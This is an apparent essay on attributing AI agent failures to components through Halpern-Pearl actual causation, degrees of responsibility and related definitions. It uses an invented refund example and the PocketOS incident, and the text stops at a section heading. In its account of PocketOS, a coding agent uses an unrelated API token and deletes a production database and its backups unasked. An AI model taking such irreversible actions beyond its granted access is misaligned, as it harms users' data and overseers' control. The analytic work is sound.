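# Which component caused an AI agent's failure? Halpern-Pearl causation, Shapley values and counterfactual replay compared

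## What it means to ask which component caused a failure

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions step by step, calls software tools and sees what they return. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and run databases. When an agent fails, the cause may lie in the model, a tool, the notes the agent carries forward or the ordinary software that connects these parts. Engineers call the search for the cause failure attribution. It matters because each component needs a different repair and often belongs to a different company. Three formal methods can be used for this search: the Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causation, which builds on a common-law test; Shapley values, from game theory; and counterfactual replay, from software debugging. They can give different answers for the same failure, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how an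 agent runs and what it means to call something a cause.

### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model reads this text, called its context, and produces either a final message to the user or a request to call a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model stops requesting tools.

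The context has a maximum length, so a person or program has to decide what stays in it. Once a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. If compaction drops a detail, the model continues without it unless the agent looks it up again.

The model also does not act directly. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's proposals from the actions the system executes, because the surrounding software approves, translates and retries proposals before they take effect. Other software therefore determines what the model reads and carries out what it writes, and either step can fail even when the model works correctly.

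How many parts to count is partly a matter of convenience. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common two-way split between the base model and everything around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold. That is too coarse for assigning blame when "everything around it" includes a database that an outside supplier runs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists eight components inside the harness alone, and admits a component only if it corresponds to a separable mechanism or failure boundary, among other tests. Four parts are enough for most incidents, and an engineer can change any one of them while leaving the other three alone:

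- the model, which reads the context and proposes the next action;
- the tools, which fetch information or change something outside the agent;
- the memory, meaning whatever the agent carries forward: stored notes, retrieved records, the conversation history and summaries of it;
- the scaffold, meaning the prompts, permissions, context management and control loop.

The boundaries between components are sometimes unclear. A bad summary of a long conversation is a memory fault, but the scaffold triggered the summary, and in early versions of Codex the model wrote it.

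### A wrong refund limit

In an invented example, a shop's support agent may approve refunds of up to $100 without a manager. Last year the limit was $500. A customer asks what the limit is, and the agent answers $500.

Any of the four components could have caused the agent to send the customer the same wrong sentence. The model may have written $500 even though the current policy page, with $100 on it, was in the context. The policy-lookup tool may have returned last year's page. The memory may have held a note from an old conversation, "refund limit is $500", and the agent relied on it. Or the tool may have returned the right page and the scaffold cut it during compaction, so that the model had to guess.

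To tell these stories apart, an investigator starts from the trajectory, the recorded sequence of one run. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes it as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here sₖ is the exact state from which the agent decides at step k (instructions, tool descriptions and full message history), aₖ is the action the model produces, oₖ is the result the tool returns, and y is a score between 0 and 1 for how the run ended. The model draws each action from a probability distribution, so the same state can lead to different actions.

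The score y comes from an outcome test, a rule for deciding whether the run failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the outcome from the agent's account of it. A booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The test also affects which causes can be found. If failure at the shop means "the customer received a wrong limit", the candidate causes are the four above. If it means "the shop paid out more than $100", a hard ceiling in the payment tool becomes relevant, because with that ceiling in place there may be no failure to explain.

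### Five equations

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations saying how each is determined by the others. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, introduces such models with variables that take only the values 1 and 0, for "it happened" and "it did not", and the shop's agent fits that format. Suppose the tool returned last year's page, the memory was clean, and the scaffold sent replies to customers without checking them:

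- T = 1 (the tool returns the outdated page)
- N = 0 (the memory holds no outdated note)
- S = 1 (the scaffold sends the reply unchecked)
- D = T ∨ N (the model drafts a reply with the wrong limit if the page or the note contains it)
- Q = D ∧ S (the customer receives the wrong limit if the draft is wrong and nothing checks it)

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The first three equations describe the conditions that day. The last two describe mechanisms, each of which runs in only one direction, so the page influences the draft but not the reverse. Solving the equations in order gives D = 1 and Q = 1, the failure that occurred.

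An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes the variables that depend on it. Formally, the chosen value replaces the variable's own equation. Setting D to 0 represents the case where the model did not quote the page because of its date. Q then becomes 0, but T stays at 1 because changing the draft does not update the policy page.

Interventions let us state the lawyers' test exactly. In Hitchcock's version, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if both values are the actual ones and setting X to at least one other value would make Y differ from y. In plainer words, the outcome would not have happened without X = x. The middle column below shows the test applied to the shop, and the right-hand column shows it applied to a variant in which the memory also held an outdated note (N = 1).

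| Intervention | Customer receives, if only the page is outdated | Customer receives, if page and note are both outdated |
|---|---|---|
| None | wrong limit | wrong limit |
| Tool returns the current page (T = 0) | right limit | wrong limit |
| Memory holds no outdated note (N = 0) | wrong limit (no change) | wrong limit |
| Model drafts the right limit (D = 0) | right limit | right limit |
| Scaffold checks the reply and corrects it (S = 0) | right limit | right limit |

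In the middle column, the but-for test finds three causes in three different components: the outdated page, the model's draft and the missing check. But-for tests normally find several causes, so the question "which component caused it?" is slightly loaded because it presumes a single answer. In experiments on real agents, *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that several distinct changes could each repair the same failed run. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses the test to score individual steps. A step scores 1, meaning it counts as responsible, if at least one replacement for it turns failure into success when all later steps are run again. Several steps in the same run can score 1 under this rule.

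The but-for test works less well in the right-hand column, where the page and the note both supply $500, so correcting only one of them changes nothing. Neither passes the test, although the model read the wrong number in both. The model's draft and the missing check still pass, so an investigator who used only the but-for test would blame the two components that failed to catch the error and overlook its two sources. Hitchcock dates the recognition that the test is inadequate to 1925 at the latest, and the Halpern-Pearl definition is one of the attempts to fix it.

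All these verdicts depend on the model's equations. Hitchcock requires a causal model to yield the values that actually occurred and to imply only true statements about what would have happened if things had been different. A trajectory is enough to check the first requirement, but usually not the second.

### What makes agents fail, and what caused this failure

Someone who asks why an agent failed may want to know what makes agents of this kind fail in general, or what caused this particular failure. Halpern, in *Actual Causality*, illustrates the difference with "smoking causes cancer" and the claim that thirty years of smoking caused Willard's cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* calls the second kind of claim token causation, and lists "singular" and "actual" causation as synonyms. The distinction is also familiar in court. In *Reference Guide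 on Epidemiology*, written for American judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) separate general causation (can this substance cause the disease?) from specific causation (did it do so in this individual?), and say that epidemiology addresses the first.

Much of the research on agent failures looks for patterns across many runs, as epidemiology does across populations. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reviews taxonomies that sort failures by type, including one that assigns them to modules such as memory, planning and action. Zhang and colleagues studied whether the model or the harness is to blame by running four scaffolds with each of four core models on six benchmarks, collecting 52,168 trajectories. The ranking of the scaffolds changed with the model and with the benchmark. This is useful to someone choosing a scaffold, and it shows why a scaffold shouldn't be called good or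 bad without naming the model inside it. It does not explain why any particular run went wrong.

If outdated pages had caused seven in ten of the shop's wrong quotes, the page would be the obvious first thing to check for Tuesday's wrong quote, but it might not have caused that one. Baumgartner and Glynn's *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'* distinguishes an actual cause from a potential cause, which could have brought about the effect but did not operate on that occasion. For example, an outdated note that stayed in storage and never entered the agent's context would be only a potential cause. An investigator searching the agent's files would find the note and might well stop looking before finding the actual cause.

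### Why the transcript is not enough

Suppose the equation for the model's draft is wrong. The model learned last year's policy during training and would have written $500 whatever page the tool returned, so the true equation is D = 1, with no T in it. The transcript is the same under both equations. The tool returns a page with $500 on it, the model writes $500, and the customer reads it. But the page is a but-for cause of the error under the first equation, while under the second it only occurred alongside the error. If the model also wrote "according to the policy page", that would be some evidence for the first equation, but the phrase is another output of the same model, and we still wouldn't know what the model would have written given a different page.

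The difficulty varies by component. The equation for Q describes program code, so anyone with access can read whether the scaffold checks replies. The transcript can also rule out some causes, since a page that never entered the context cannot have misled the model. But nobody can read the equation for D from code. Finding it requires running the model with other inputs, more than once each because its answers vary.

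*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, concludes that most attribution methods infer responsibility from recorded runs. Wang, Sun and colleagues write that such evidence can identify plausible sources of a failure, but that association alone does not show that changing the suspected component would have changed the outcome.

Ma and colleagues measured how often plausible diagnoses fail when tested. They had a language model read the logs of failed runs and name a faulty step. They then edited the instruction or plan at that step and ran the agent onward three times. They counted a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agent mostly carried out the edit but neither succeeded nor got appreciably further. On 63 attempts at the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require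 web research, they validated 22 diagnoses and refuted 15. Another 8 were partly validated and 18 were inconclusive, often because the agent could not carry out the edit. On a harder set of 99 attempts, they validated 16 and refuted 21. Each set therefore had 37 diagnoses that were clearly validated or refuted, of which 41 percent were wrong in the first set and 57 percent in the second.

One refuted diagnosis, on a question about a train timetable, was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again did not help.

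The diagnoses came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A current model would presumably do better, so the percentages are out of date. A successful repair also does not prove that the diagnosis was correct or complete, because an edited instruction can steer the agent around a fault that the diagnosis never mentioned. For this reason, *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) does not treat a root cause it names as the only one, even when a matching intervention improves the case.

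### Three methods and three people asking

The Halpern-Pearl definition keeps the but-for test but lets the investigator hold chosen variables at their actual values while testing a candidate, which reveals causes that a backup would otherwise mask. A component's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the components could be added. In counterfactual replay, the investigator re-runs a recorded trajectory from some point with one thing changed and checks whether the failure returns.

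Which of them is useful depends on who is asking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that an attribution decides which component engineers repair and sometimes who is held accountable, which are different purposes. The shop's engineer wants a change that prevents the next wrong quote. Based on the table, the engineer should probably add the check, which works in both columns, even if the outdated page started the problem. The engineer hardly needs to know what happened on Tuesday to choose this repair.

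An auditor needs to know which component caused a failure, and has to write a finding that a sceptical reader can challenge. Jarmak gives an example of how easily such a finding can change. A planning agent selects an obsolete software interface, a coding agent implements it faithfully, and a verifier reports the failure. The planner looks responsible until the auditor learns that the index the planner consulted had supplied outdated documentation. To decide which component was responsible, the auditor needs a record of what each one received and what each was supposed to check.

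The companies involved must also divide the loss. If the shop honours the $500 it promised, the supplier of the lookup tool will blame the missing check and the shop will blame the outdated page. Both are right by the but-for test, but the test doesn't determine how much of the $400 difference each should pay.

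## The PocketOS database deletion and the Halpern-Pearl definition

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a storage volume at Railway, a cloud provider, and the volume's backups were also deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The model, the coding tool, the customer and the cloud provider each contributed to the deletion, so the case suits a definition of causation that tests candidate causes one at a time.

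### The accounts of the deletion

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted about thirty hours after the deletion. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. For that it needed an API token, a string that authorises a program to send commands to Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single request, Railway's API required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

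In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Abdelwahab also acknowledges that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the web dashboard, while the same command sent through the API took effect immediately.

The two accounts disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that each is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab lists several levels of access, from a whole account down to a single project, and says this token had the broadest. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. They also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway kept them on the volume they were supposed to protect, and Railway's *Backups* documentation page does include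 the caveat that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered all the data, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). At the time of that report, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay.

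Railway's records can confirm the request, the token's permissions and the deletion. Crane's account is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch and the token's original purpose. The evidence for the agent's reason is weaker. When Crane asked it afterwards why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but a model writes such an answer after the event, from a conversation in which someone has just told it that something went badly wrong, so the answer may not describe what produced the earlier request. It is also unclear whether the agent broke the rule it quoted, because that rule forbids destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and a database volume is not in git.

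### Five conditions

The incident fits a small structural causal model. Five variables describe conditions on the day and a sixth describes the outcome:

- M = 1 (the model requests the deletion)
- G = 1 (the scaffold sends the request without asking a person)
- K = 1 (the token authorises the deletion of this volume)
- C = 1 (the API deletes at once, with no confirmation and no undo period)
- B = 1 (deleting the volume takes its backups too)
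- L = M ∧ G ∧ K ∧ C ∧ B (PocketOS loses access to its current data and to the volume's backups)

M belongs to the model, G and K to the scaffold (which includes permissions), and C and B to the tool. No account mentions a fault in the agent's memory.

Each condition needs a definite alternative. A confirmation prompt might not have stopped an agent that could answer it, which is why Crane asks for a confirmation that no agent can complete. An undo period would have worked whatever the agent did. The token scopes that Abdelwahab lists limit which projects a token can reach, so a token restricted to the production project might still have been able to delete the production volume. K = 0 therefore has to mean a token that could not delete this volume, and the equation assumes that the agent would not have searched for one that could.

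The outcome must be defined with the same care. L is a loss of access on 24 April. If it were permanent loss of the data, there would be no failure to explain, because Railway recovered the data. A summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still describes significant data loss and doesn't mention the recovery, so an auditor who took the outcome from that record could look for the cause of a permanent loss that didn't happen.

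### The three clauses

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published their definition of actual causation in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it, and this modified version is the easiest to apply. It is always relative to a causal model and a context, meaning the values of whatever lies outside the model. Let X be one or more variables, x their actual values and φ the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

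- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: there is a set W of other variables, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that φ does not happen when X is set to x′ and every variable in W stays at its actual value w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where ¬ means "not".
- AC3: X is minimal, so that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The variables in W are the witness, although Halpern's formal witness also includes their values and the alternative x′. AC2 is the but-for test with the option to hold the variables in W at their actual values. If W is empty, AC2 is exactly the but-for test, which is why Halpern can prove that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition. AC3 excludes causes that contain unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

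The model's request, M = 1, meets all three conditions for being a cause of L = 1. AC1 holds because M = 1 and L = 1 both happened. AC2 holds with an empty witness because setting M to 0, with nothing frozen, makes L = 0. AC3 holds because a cause with only one variable can't be made smaller. The same reasoning applies to G, K, C and B. The combination "M = 1 and K = 1" fails AC3 because M = 1 alone satisfies AC1 and AC2.

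So all five conditions are actual causes of the loss. Two of them, the missing approval gate and the missing confirmation, are omissions, which the definition counts as causes in the same way as actions. The equations don't represent whether anyone had a duty to supply the missing safeguards.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility doesn't separate the five conditions in the PocketOS model. *Responsibility and Blame* defines it as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. In an election won 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each of the eleven has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has responsibility 1. In the PocketOS model, k is 0 for every condition, so the model's request, the missing gate, the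 token, the API and the backups all get 1. These degrees add up to 5, so they aren't shares of a whole. They also don't settle Crane's dispute with Railway, because Crane could accept all five and still hold Railway mainly at fault.

### A job that would have deleted the volume anyway

The definition does more work when there is a backup cause. Suppose, as an invented variant, that PocketOS had a forgotten clean-up job that would have deleted the same volume an hour later. The job has its own authority to delete, doesn't need the agent's token, and would have taken the backups too. This is preemption, since one fault produces the failure before a second can. The model needs three more variables and a new equation for the loss:

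- J = 1 (the job is scheduled)
- Vₐ = M ∧ G ∧ K ∧ C (the agent's request deletes the volume)
- Vⱼ = J ∧ ¬Vₐ (the job deletes the volume, if it is still there)
- L = (Vₐ ∨ Vⱼ) ∧ B (the volume goes, and its backups with it)

In the actual run, Vₐ = 1, and Vⱼ = 0 because the job found nothing to delete. If M were 0, the agent would delete nothing (Vₐ = 0), but the job would delete the volume an hour later (Vⱼ = 1), and PocketOS would still lose its data. The model's request therefore fails the but-for test, and the missing gate, the token and the API fail it for the same reason. Only the backup arrangement passes. An auditor who relied on this test would have to report that the agent did not cause the data loss, even though it deleted the database.

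The modified definition lets the auditor hold Vⱼ at its actual value of 0, because the job did not delete the volume that day. Setting M to 0 then gives Vₐ = 0 and L = 0, so the request is again a cause, with {Vⱼ} as its witness. The gate, the token and the API are also causes again, with the same witness.

Freezing variables does not make the job a cause. Setting J to 0 leaves Vₐ at 1, because the agent's request doesn't depend on the job, and no choice of frozen variables changes that. J = 1 isn't part of a larger cause either. Most people would want these verdicts, but the other two methods have trouble matching them, since a Shapley calculation gives the idle job a share of the responsibility and a plain replay without the agent's request still ends in a deletion.

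The structure comes from a standard example in philosophy, which Halpern also uses. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws, so her throw is the cause.

### Two deletions at once

Now suppose the two deletions arrive together and either one is sufficient, so that L = M ∨ J if the other conditions stay as they were. This is overdetermination, and the versions of the definition give different results for it.

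The 2001 and 2005 versions allow the investigator to set other variables to values they did not have. If the job had never been scheduled (J = 0), the loss would depend on the agent's request, and if the agent had made no request (M = 0), the loss would depend on the job. Each is therefore a cause by itself. The 2015 version allows other variables to be held only at their actual values, and J and M were both 1. Holding variables at those values never makes the loss depend on either J or M alone, but setting both to 0 prevents it, so the cause is the pair "M = 1 and J = 1". Halpern calls each member part of a cause, and remarks that parts of causes in the new version often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. Likewise, in the refund example, where the policy page and the memory note both held last year's limit, the page and the note are two causes under the 2005 version and one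 cause with two parts under the 2015 version.

This affects what an auditor should write. "The outdated page caused the wrong quote" is true under one version and false under the other. "The outdated page was part of the cause" is safer, because Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions, though a cause under an earlier version is not always part of a cause under the 2015 one.

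The earlier versions let an investigator imagine other values for the variables, which could make almost anything count as a cause, so they need extra conditions. The 2001 version adds a sufficiency test. With the candidate at its actual value, the outcome must still occur under the imagined changes, even when any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. A counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl shows that this test is too weak. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with his own gun. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the investigator may imagine that B shot and C did not, in which case the death depends on A's loading. A corresponding mistake in an audit would be to blame a broad token in the settings of a second agent that never ran. The 2005 version prevents this mistake by requiring the outcome to occur even when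 the investigator makes only some of the imagined changes. If C does not shoot and B is left as he was, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause.

Later counterexamples include Brad Weslake's lamp, which has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights when any two match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are at −1. Intuitively A contributes nothing, but the 2005 version counts it as a cause because A would have mattered if B had also been at 1. The 2015 version doesn't consider that possibility, since B was at −1. It also needs no separate sufficiency test, because returning variables to their actual values cannot change the actual outcome.

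### Counting what changed and counting what stayed fixed

Chockler and Halpern wrote their definition of responsibility for the 2001 version, and it counts only variables that take new values. In the clean-up-job variant, the witness Vⱼ keeps its actual value, so k is 0 and the agent's request has responsibility 1. In the 2015 version, witness variables always keep their actual values, so a natural adaptation is to count every variable in the cause and the witness and divide 1 by the total. The request then has responsibility 1/2, because one variable is changed and one is held fixed.

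| Condition in the variant | But-for cause | Actual cause (2015) | Grade, counting changes only | Grade, counting held variables too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's request, missing gate, token or immediate deletion | no | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Backups deleted with the volume | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Scheduled job | no | no | 0 | 0 |

When the two deletions arrive together, both rules give the agent's request 1/2, because the other deletion has to change as well. So only the first rule distinguishes preemption from overdetermination.

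Another weakness of the second rule is that the agent's grade depends on how many variables the investigator uses to describe the same deletion. If three clean-up jobs were queued one behind the other, each with its own variable, the investigator would have to freeze all three, and the grade would fall to 1/4. If a single variable recorded whether any job had deleted the volume, the grade would stay at 1/2. An agent's supplier would have a reason to prefer the longer list of variables.

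Chockler and Halpern raise a doubt about the first rule too. Freezing Vⱼ at 0 while the agent does nothing means that a reliable job runs on an intact volume but fails to delete it. They discuss the same oddity in the rock-throwing case, where Billy's perfectly accurate throw would have to miss. If such settings aren't allowed, the investigator has to remove Billy's throw instead, and Suzy's grade falls from 1 to 1/2. Here, the investigator would have to remove the job, and the request's grade would also fall to 1/2.

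These grades reflect how much redundancy surrounded a component, not how much it was at fault. In the refund example with two outdated sources, the page and the note each score 1/2 simply because the other was also there, while the model's draft and the missing check each score 1.

### Normality and blame

People do rank causes, partly by asking what was abnormal. A struck match and oxygen are both but-for causes of a fire, but people usually name only the match. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that structural equations alone don't fully capture causality, and added a theory of defaults, meaning assumptions about what normally happens.

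People can judge causes differently in two stories that have the same equations. In the first, either of two fires is enough to burn down a building, and both count as causes. In the second, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so "no poison" and "antidote" play the same roles in the equations as the two fires. But hardly anyone would say the antidote saved the victim, because nobody expected poison in the coffee.

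Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore rank possible worlds by how normal they are. A witness counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. One cause is better than another if its best witness describes a more normal world. The ranking can be partial, so some worlds may not be comparable.

For PocketOS, this exercise gives a disputable answer. The world in which the agent stops and asks looks more normal than the actual one, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. It is less clear that a world in which the backups survive is more normal. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deleted its backups, which is what happened on 24 April, and the API had always deleted volumes immediately. If "normal" means "as usual", the agent's request is the best cause and Railway's design is background. If it means "as good practice requires",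 a world with separate backups is also more normal, and Railway's design ranks higher as a cause. Crane argues from the second standard. Abdelwahab uses a bit of both, pointing out that automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API's behaviour but admitting that Railway's own philosophy was to make every action undoable. The formalism works with either ranking and gives an auditor no basis for choosing between them.

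Considering normality can also undo the definition's repair for preemption. In the clean-up-job variant, the witness is a world where the job was scheduled but failed to act. An auditor might judge that this world can't be ranked for normality against one where an agent deletes a production database unasked. In that case the witness doesn't count, and the request is no longer a cause by itself. The smallest change that still prevents the loss removes both the request and the job, so the idle job becomes part of the cause.

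Chockler and Halpern account for ignorance with a separate measure, the degree of blame. They take the situations a person considered possible before acting, compute the person's degree of responsibility in each, and average the results, weighted by probability. For example, suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

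Crane writes that he had no idea the token could delete volumes and would never have stored it had he known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he saw a 1-in-1,000 chance that storing it would be decisive for such a loss. His degree of blame for storing it would be 0.001. If someone who understood what the token could do would have put the chance at 1 in 50, his degree of blame by that person's standard would be 0.02. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have used both what a person believed and what the person should have believed. An auditor can usually document the second more easily, by dating and quoting Railway's token page and backup documentation.

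### Who chooses the variables

The clean-up job was not part of the cause because the model included Vₐ and Vⱼ, which record what actually deleted the volume. If we omit these variables and write L = (M ∨ J) ∧ B, with the other conditions fixed, the preemption case has the same equations as two simultaneous deletions. The job is then part of the cause again, although the incident has not changed.

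That is the most serious objection to using the definition in a dispute, because someone has to choose the variables and the parties have different interests. In an example from Halpern, lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice for a forest fire, and together they are the cause. If we add a variable for "match without lightning" and say that the fire occurs if there is lightning or if that variable is 1, then when both are present, the lightning alone is the cause and the match isn't part of any cause. Likewise, in a model of two simultaneous deletions, adding a variable for "job without agent" would make the agent the only cause, and adding one for "agent without job" would make the job the only cause.

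Halpern replies that this is a feature. A variable belongs in the model if we care about the mechanism it describes, so adding that extra variable narrows the question to whether the lightning was responsible. In the Suzy and Billy example, we call Suzy the cause because her rock hit the bottle, so we can't expect to reach that conclusion from a model that omits this fact. He adds that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that at most one can show it is useful.

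The reply is fair to the definition, but it shifts the argument to which variables the causal model should include. In the clean-up-job variant, it is reasonable to include Vₐ and Vⱼ because Railway's logs could show which request removed the volume. But no one could have observed an event corresponding to "job without agent". Requiring each variable to match something in the record would exclude some of the more convenient choices, though the definition does not require this.

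The range of values a variable can take may affect what counts as a cause. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, when 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only A is a cause. Under the 2005 version, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributor anyway. In a review of Halpern's book, Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour warned more generally that a formula that works well for machinery can conflict with intuition in legal examples, where judgements change with the description of events.

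### The cost of checking

Showing that a single candidate is a cause means finding a witness. Testing a proposed witness is quick, but there may be very many to try. The clean-up-job model has nine variables. When M is the candidate, each of the seven variables other than M and the outcome can be frozen or left free, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible witnesses. A model with 200 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁹⁸, a number with sixty digits.

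Halpern shows that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, which means that a correct answer is easy to verify but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Joint causes also require confirming that no smaller set would do. This makes the problem complete for D₁ᵖ, a class that combines a search for a witness with a proof that another kind of witness doesn't exist. The earlier versions are harder because they require a search for an imagined setting and then a check that the outcome still holds under every partial return to the actual values. The 2001 version is therefore one level higher in the hierarchy of complexity classes (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), and the 2005 version is complete for the corresponding combined class (D₂ᵖ).

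Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, measured the practical effect on randomly generated models with yes-or-no variables. A checker for the 2015 definition, which also searched for joint causes, exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. A checker for their own definition took a median of under one second with 20 variables when no variable depended directly on more than three others. The advantage shrank as the number of direct dependencies per variable grew.

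Agents fit this condition badly. An agent's fortieth action can depend on every earlier message in its context, so a model with one variable per step has variables with dozens of direct inputs. An auditor can group the steps into a handful of variables, as in the PocketOS model, and do the calculation by hand. Finding out whether the equations are true is much harder, for instance whether this agent would have searched for another token if the first had failed.

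### Definitions that conflict

Lee and Bareinboim are mainly concerned that the existing definitions contradict one another on simple cases. They separate dependence from production, which usually occur together. An outcome depends on a cause if it would have been different without that cause, and a cause produces an outcome if its influence reaches the outcome through a chain of intermediate events. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering did not depend on it.

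A switch poses the opposite difficulty. Imagine a scaffold that chooses the first of two deletion tools, either of which would delete the volume. Intuitively, the choice of tool did not cause the deletion, since the volume would have been deleted either way. But under the 2015 definition, an auditor may hold fixed that the second tool did not run, imagine that the scaffold had chosen it, and find that the volume survives. The scaffold's choice then counts as a cause because of a world in which it selects a tool that does nothing. Halpern handles cases like this by appealing to normality, because such a world is less normal than the actual one. Lee and Bareinboim would prefer a structural definition that gives the right result without normality, which they would keep as a separate layer.

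Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens proposed a definition in 2018 that rejects switches, by requiring that the alternative would not have produced the outcome too. The same requirement rules out the agent in the clean-up-job variant, because without its request the job would have produced the deletion. Beckers loosened the requirement in 2021, which brought the agent back and the switch with it. Lee and Bareinboim set the verdicts side by side, and translated to deletions they look like this:

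| Definition | Agent deletes the volume before a job can | Scaffold picks one of two deletion tools | Agent and job delete it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | agent is a cause | choice is a cause | each is a cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | agent is a cause | choice is a cause | each is part of a cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018 | agent is not a cause | choice is not a cause | each is a cause |
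| Beckers, 2021 | agent is a cause | choice is a cause | each is a cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim, 2026 | agent is a cause | choice is not a cause | each is a cause |

Their definition restricts the witness to variables unaffected by changing the candidate cause. It also requires every intermediate event in the chain to be a cause itself, and it rejects the candidate if its alternative would qualify in the same way. When the candidate is the scaffold's choice, both tools respond to the change, so neither can serve as a witness and the deletion happens regardless. In the clean-up-job variant, the job's schedule doesn't respond to the agent, so an investigator may consider what would happen without the job, and the agent's request counts as a cause.

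Halpern proved in 2016 that repeatedly adding variables to a model can make a Halpern-Pearl verdict alternate endlessly between "cause" and "not a cause", even when the relations among the original variables stay the same, unless normality assumptions prevent it. Lee and Bareinboim prove that under their definition, the verdict in Halpern's construction settles at "not a cause".

The good verdicts in the last row of the table still depend on how the story is modelled, as Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge. Suppose the clean-up job first checks for the agent's request and cancels itself if it finds one. The same request still deletes the volume at the same moment, and the job stays idle as before. But the job's behaviour now depends on the agent's, so it can't serve as a witness. The new definition therefore classes the agent's request as a switch, not a cause, because of a line of code in a job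 that never ran. The 2015 definition still counts the request as a cause.

Lee and Bareinboim remedy this by making the outcome more specific. If the outcome is "the agent's request deleted the volume", it would not have happened without the request, whatever the job was going to do. An auditor can find that the request was a cause under any version of the definition, and even with the plain but-for test. That finding would be of limited help to a customer claiming damages in the variant, who would have to explain what loss the agent caused when the job would have deleted the same data an hour later.

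## The Claude Code decline and Shapley values for components

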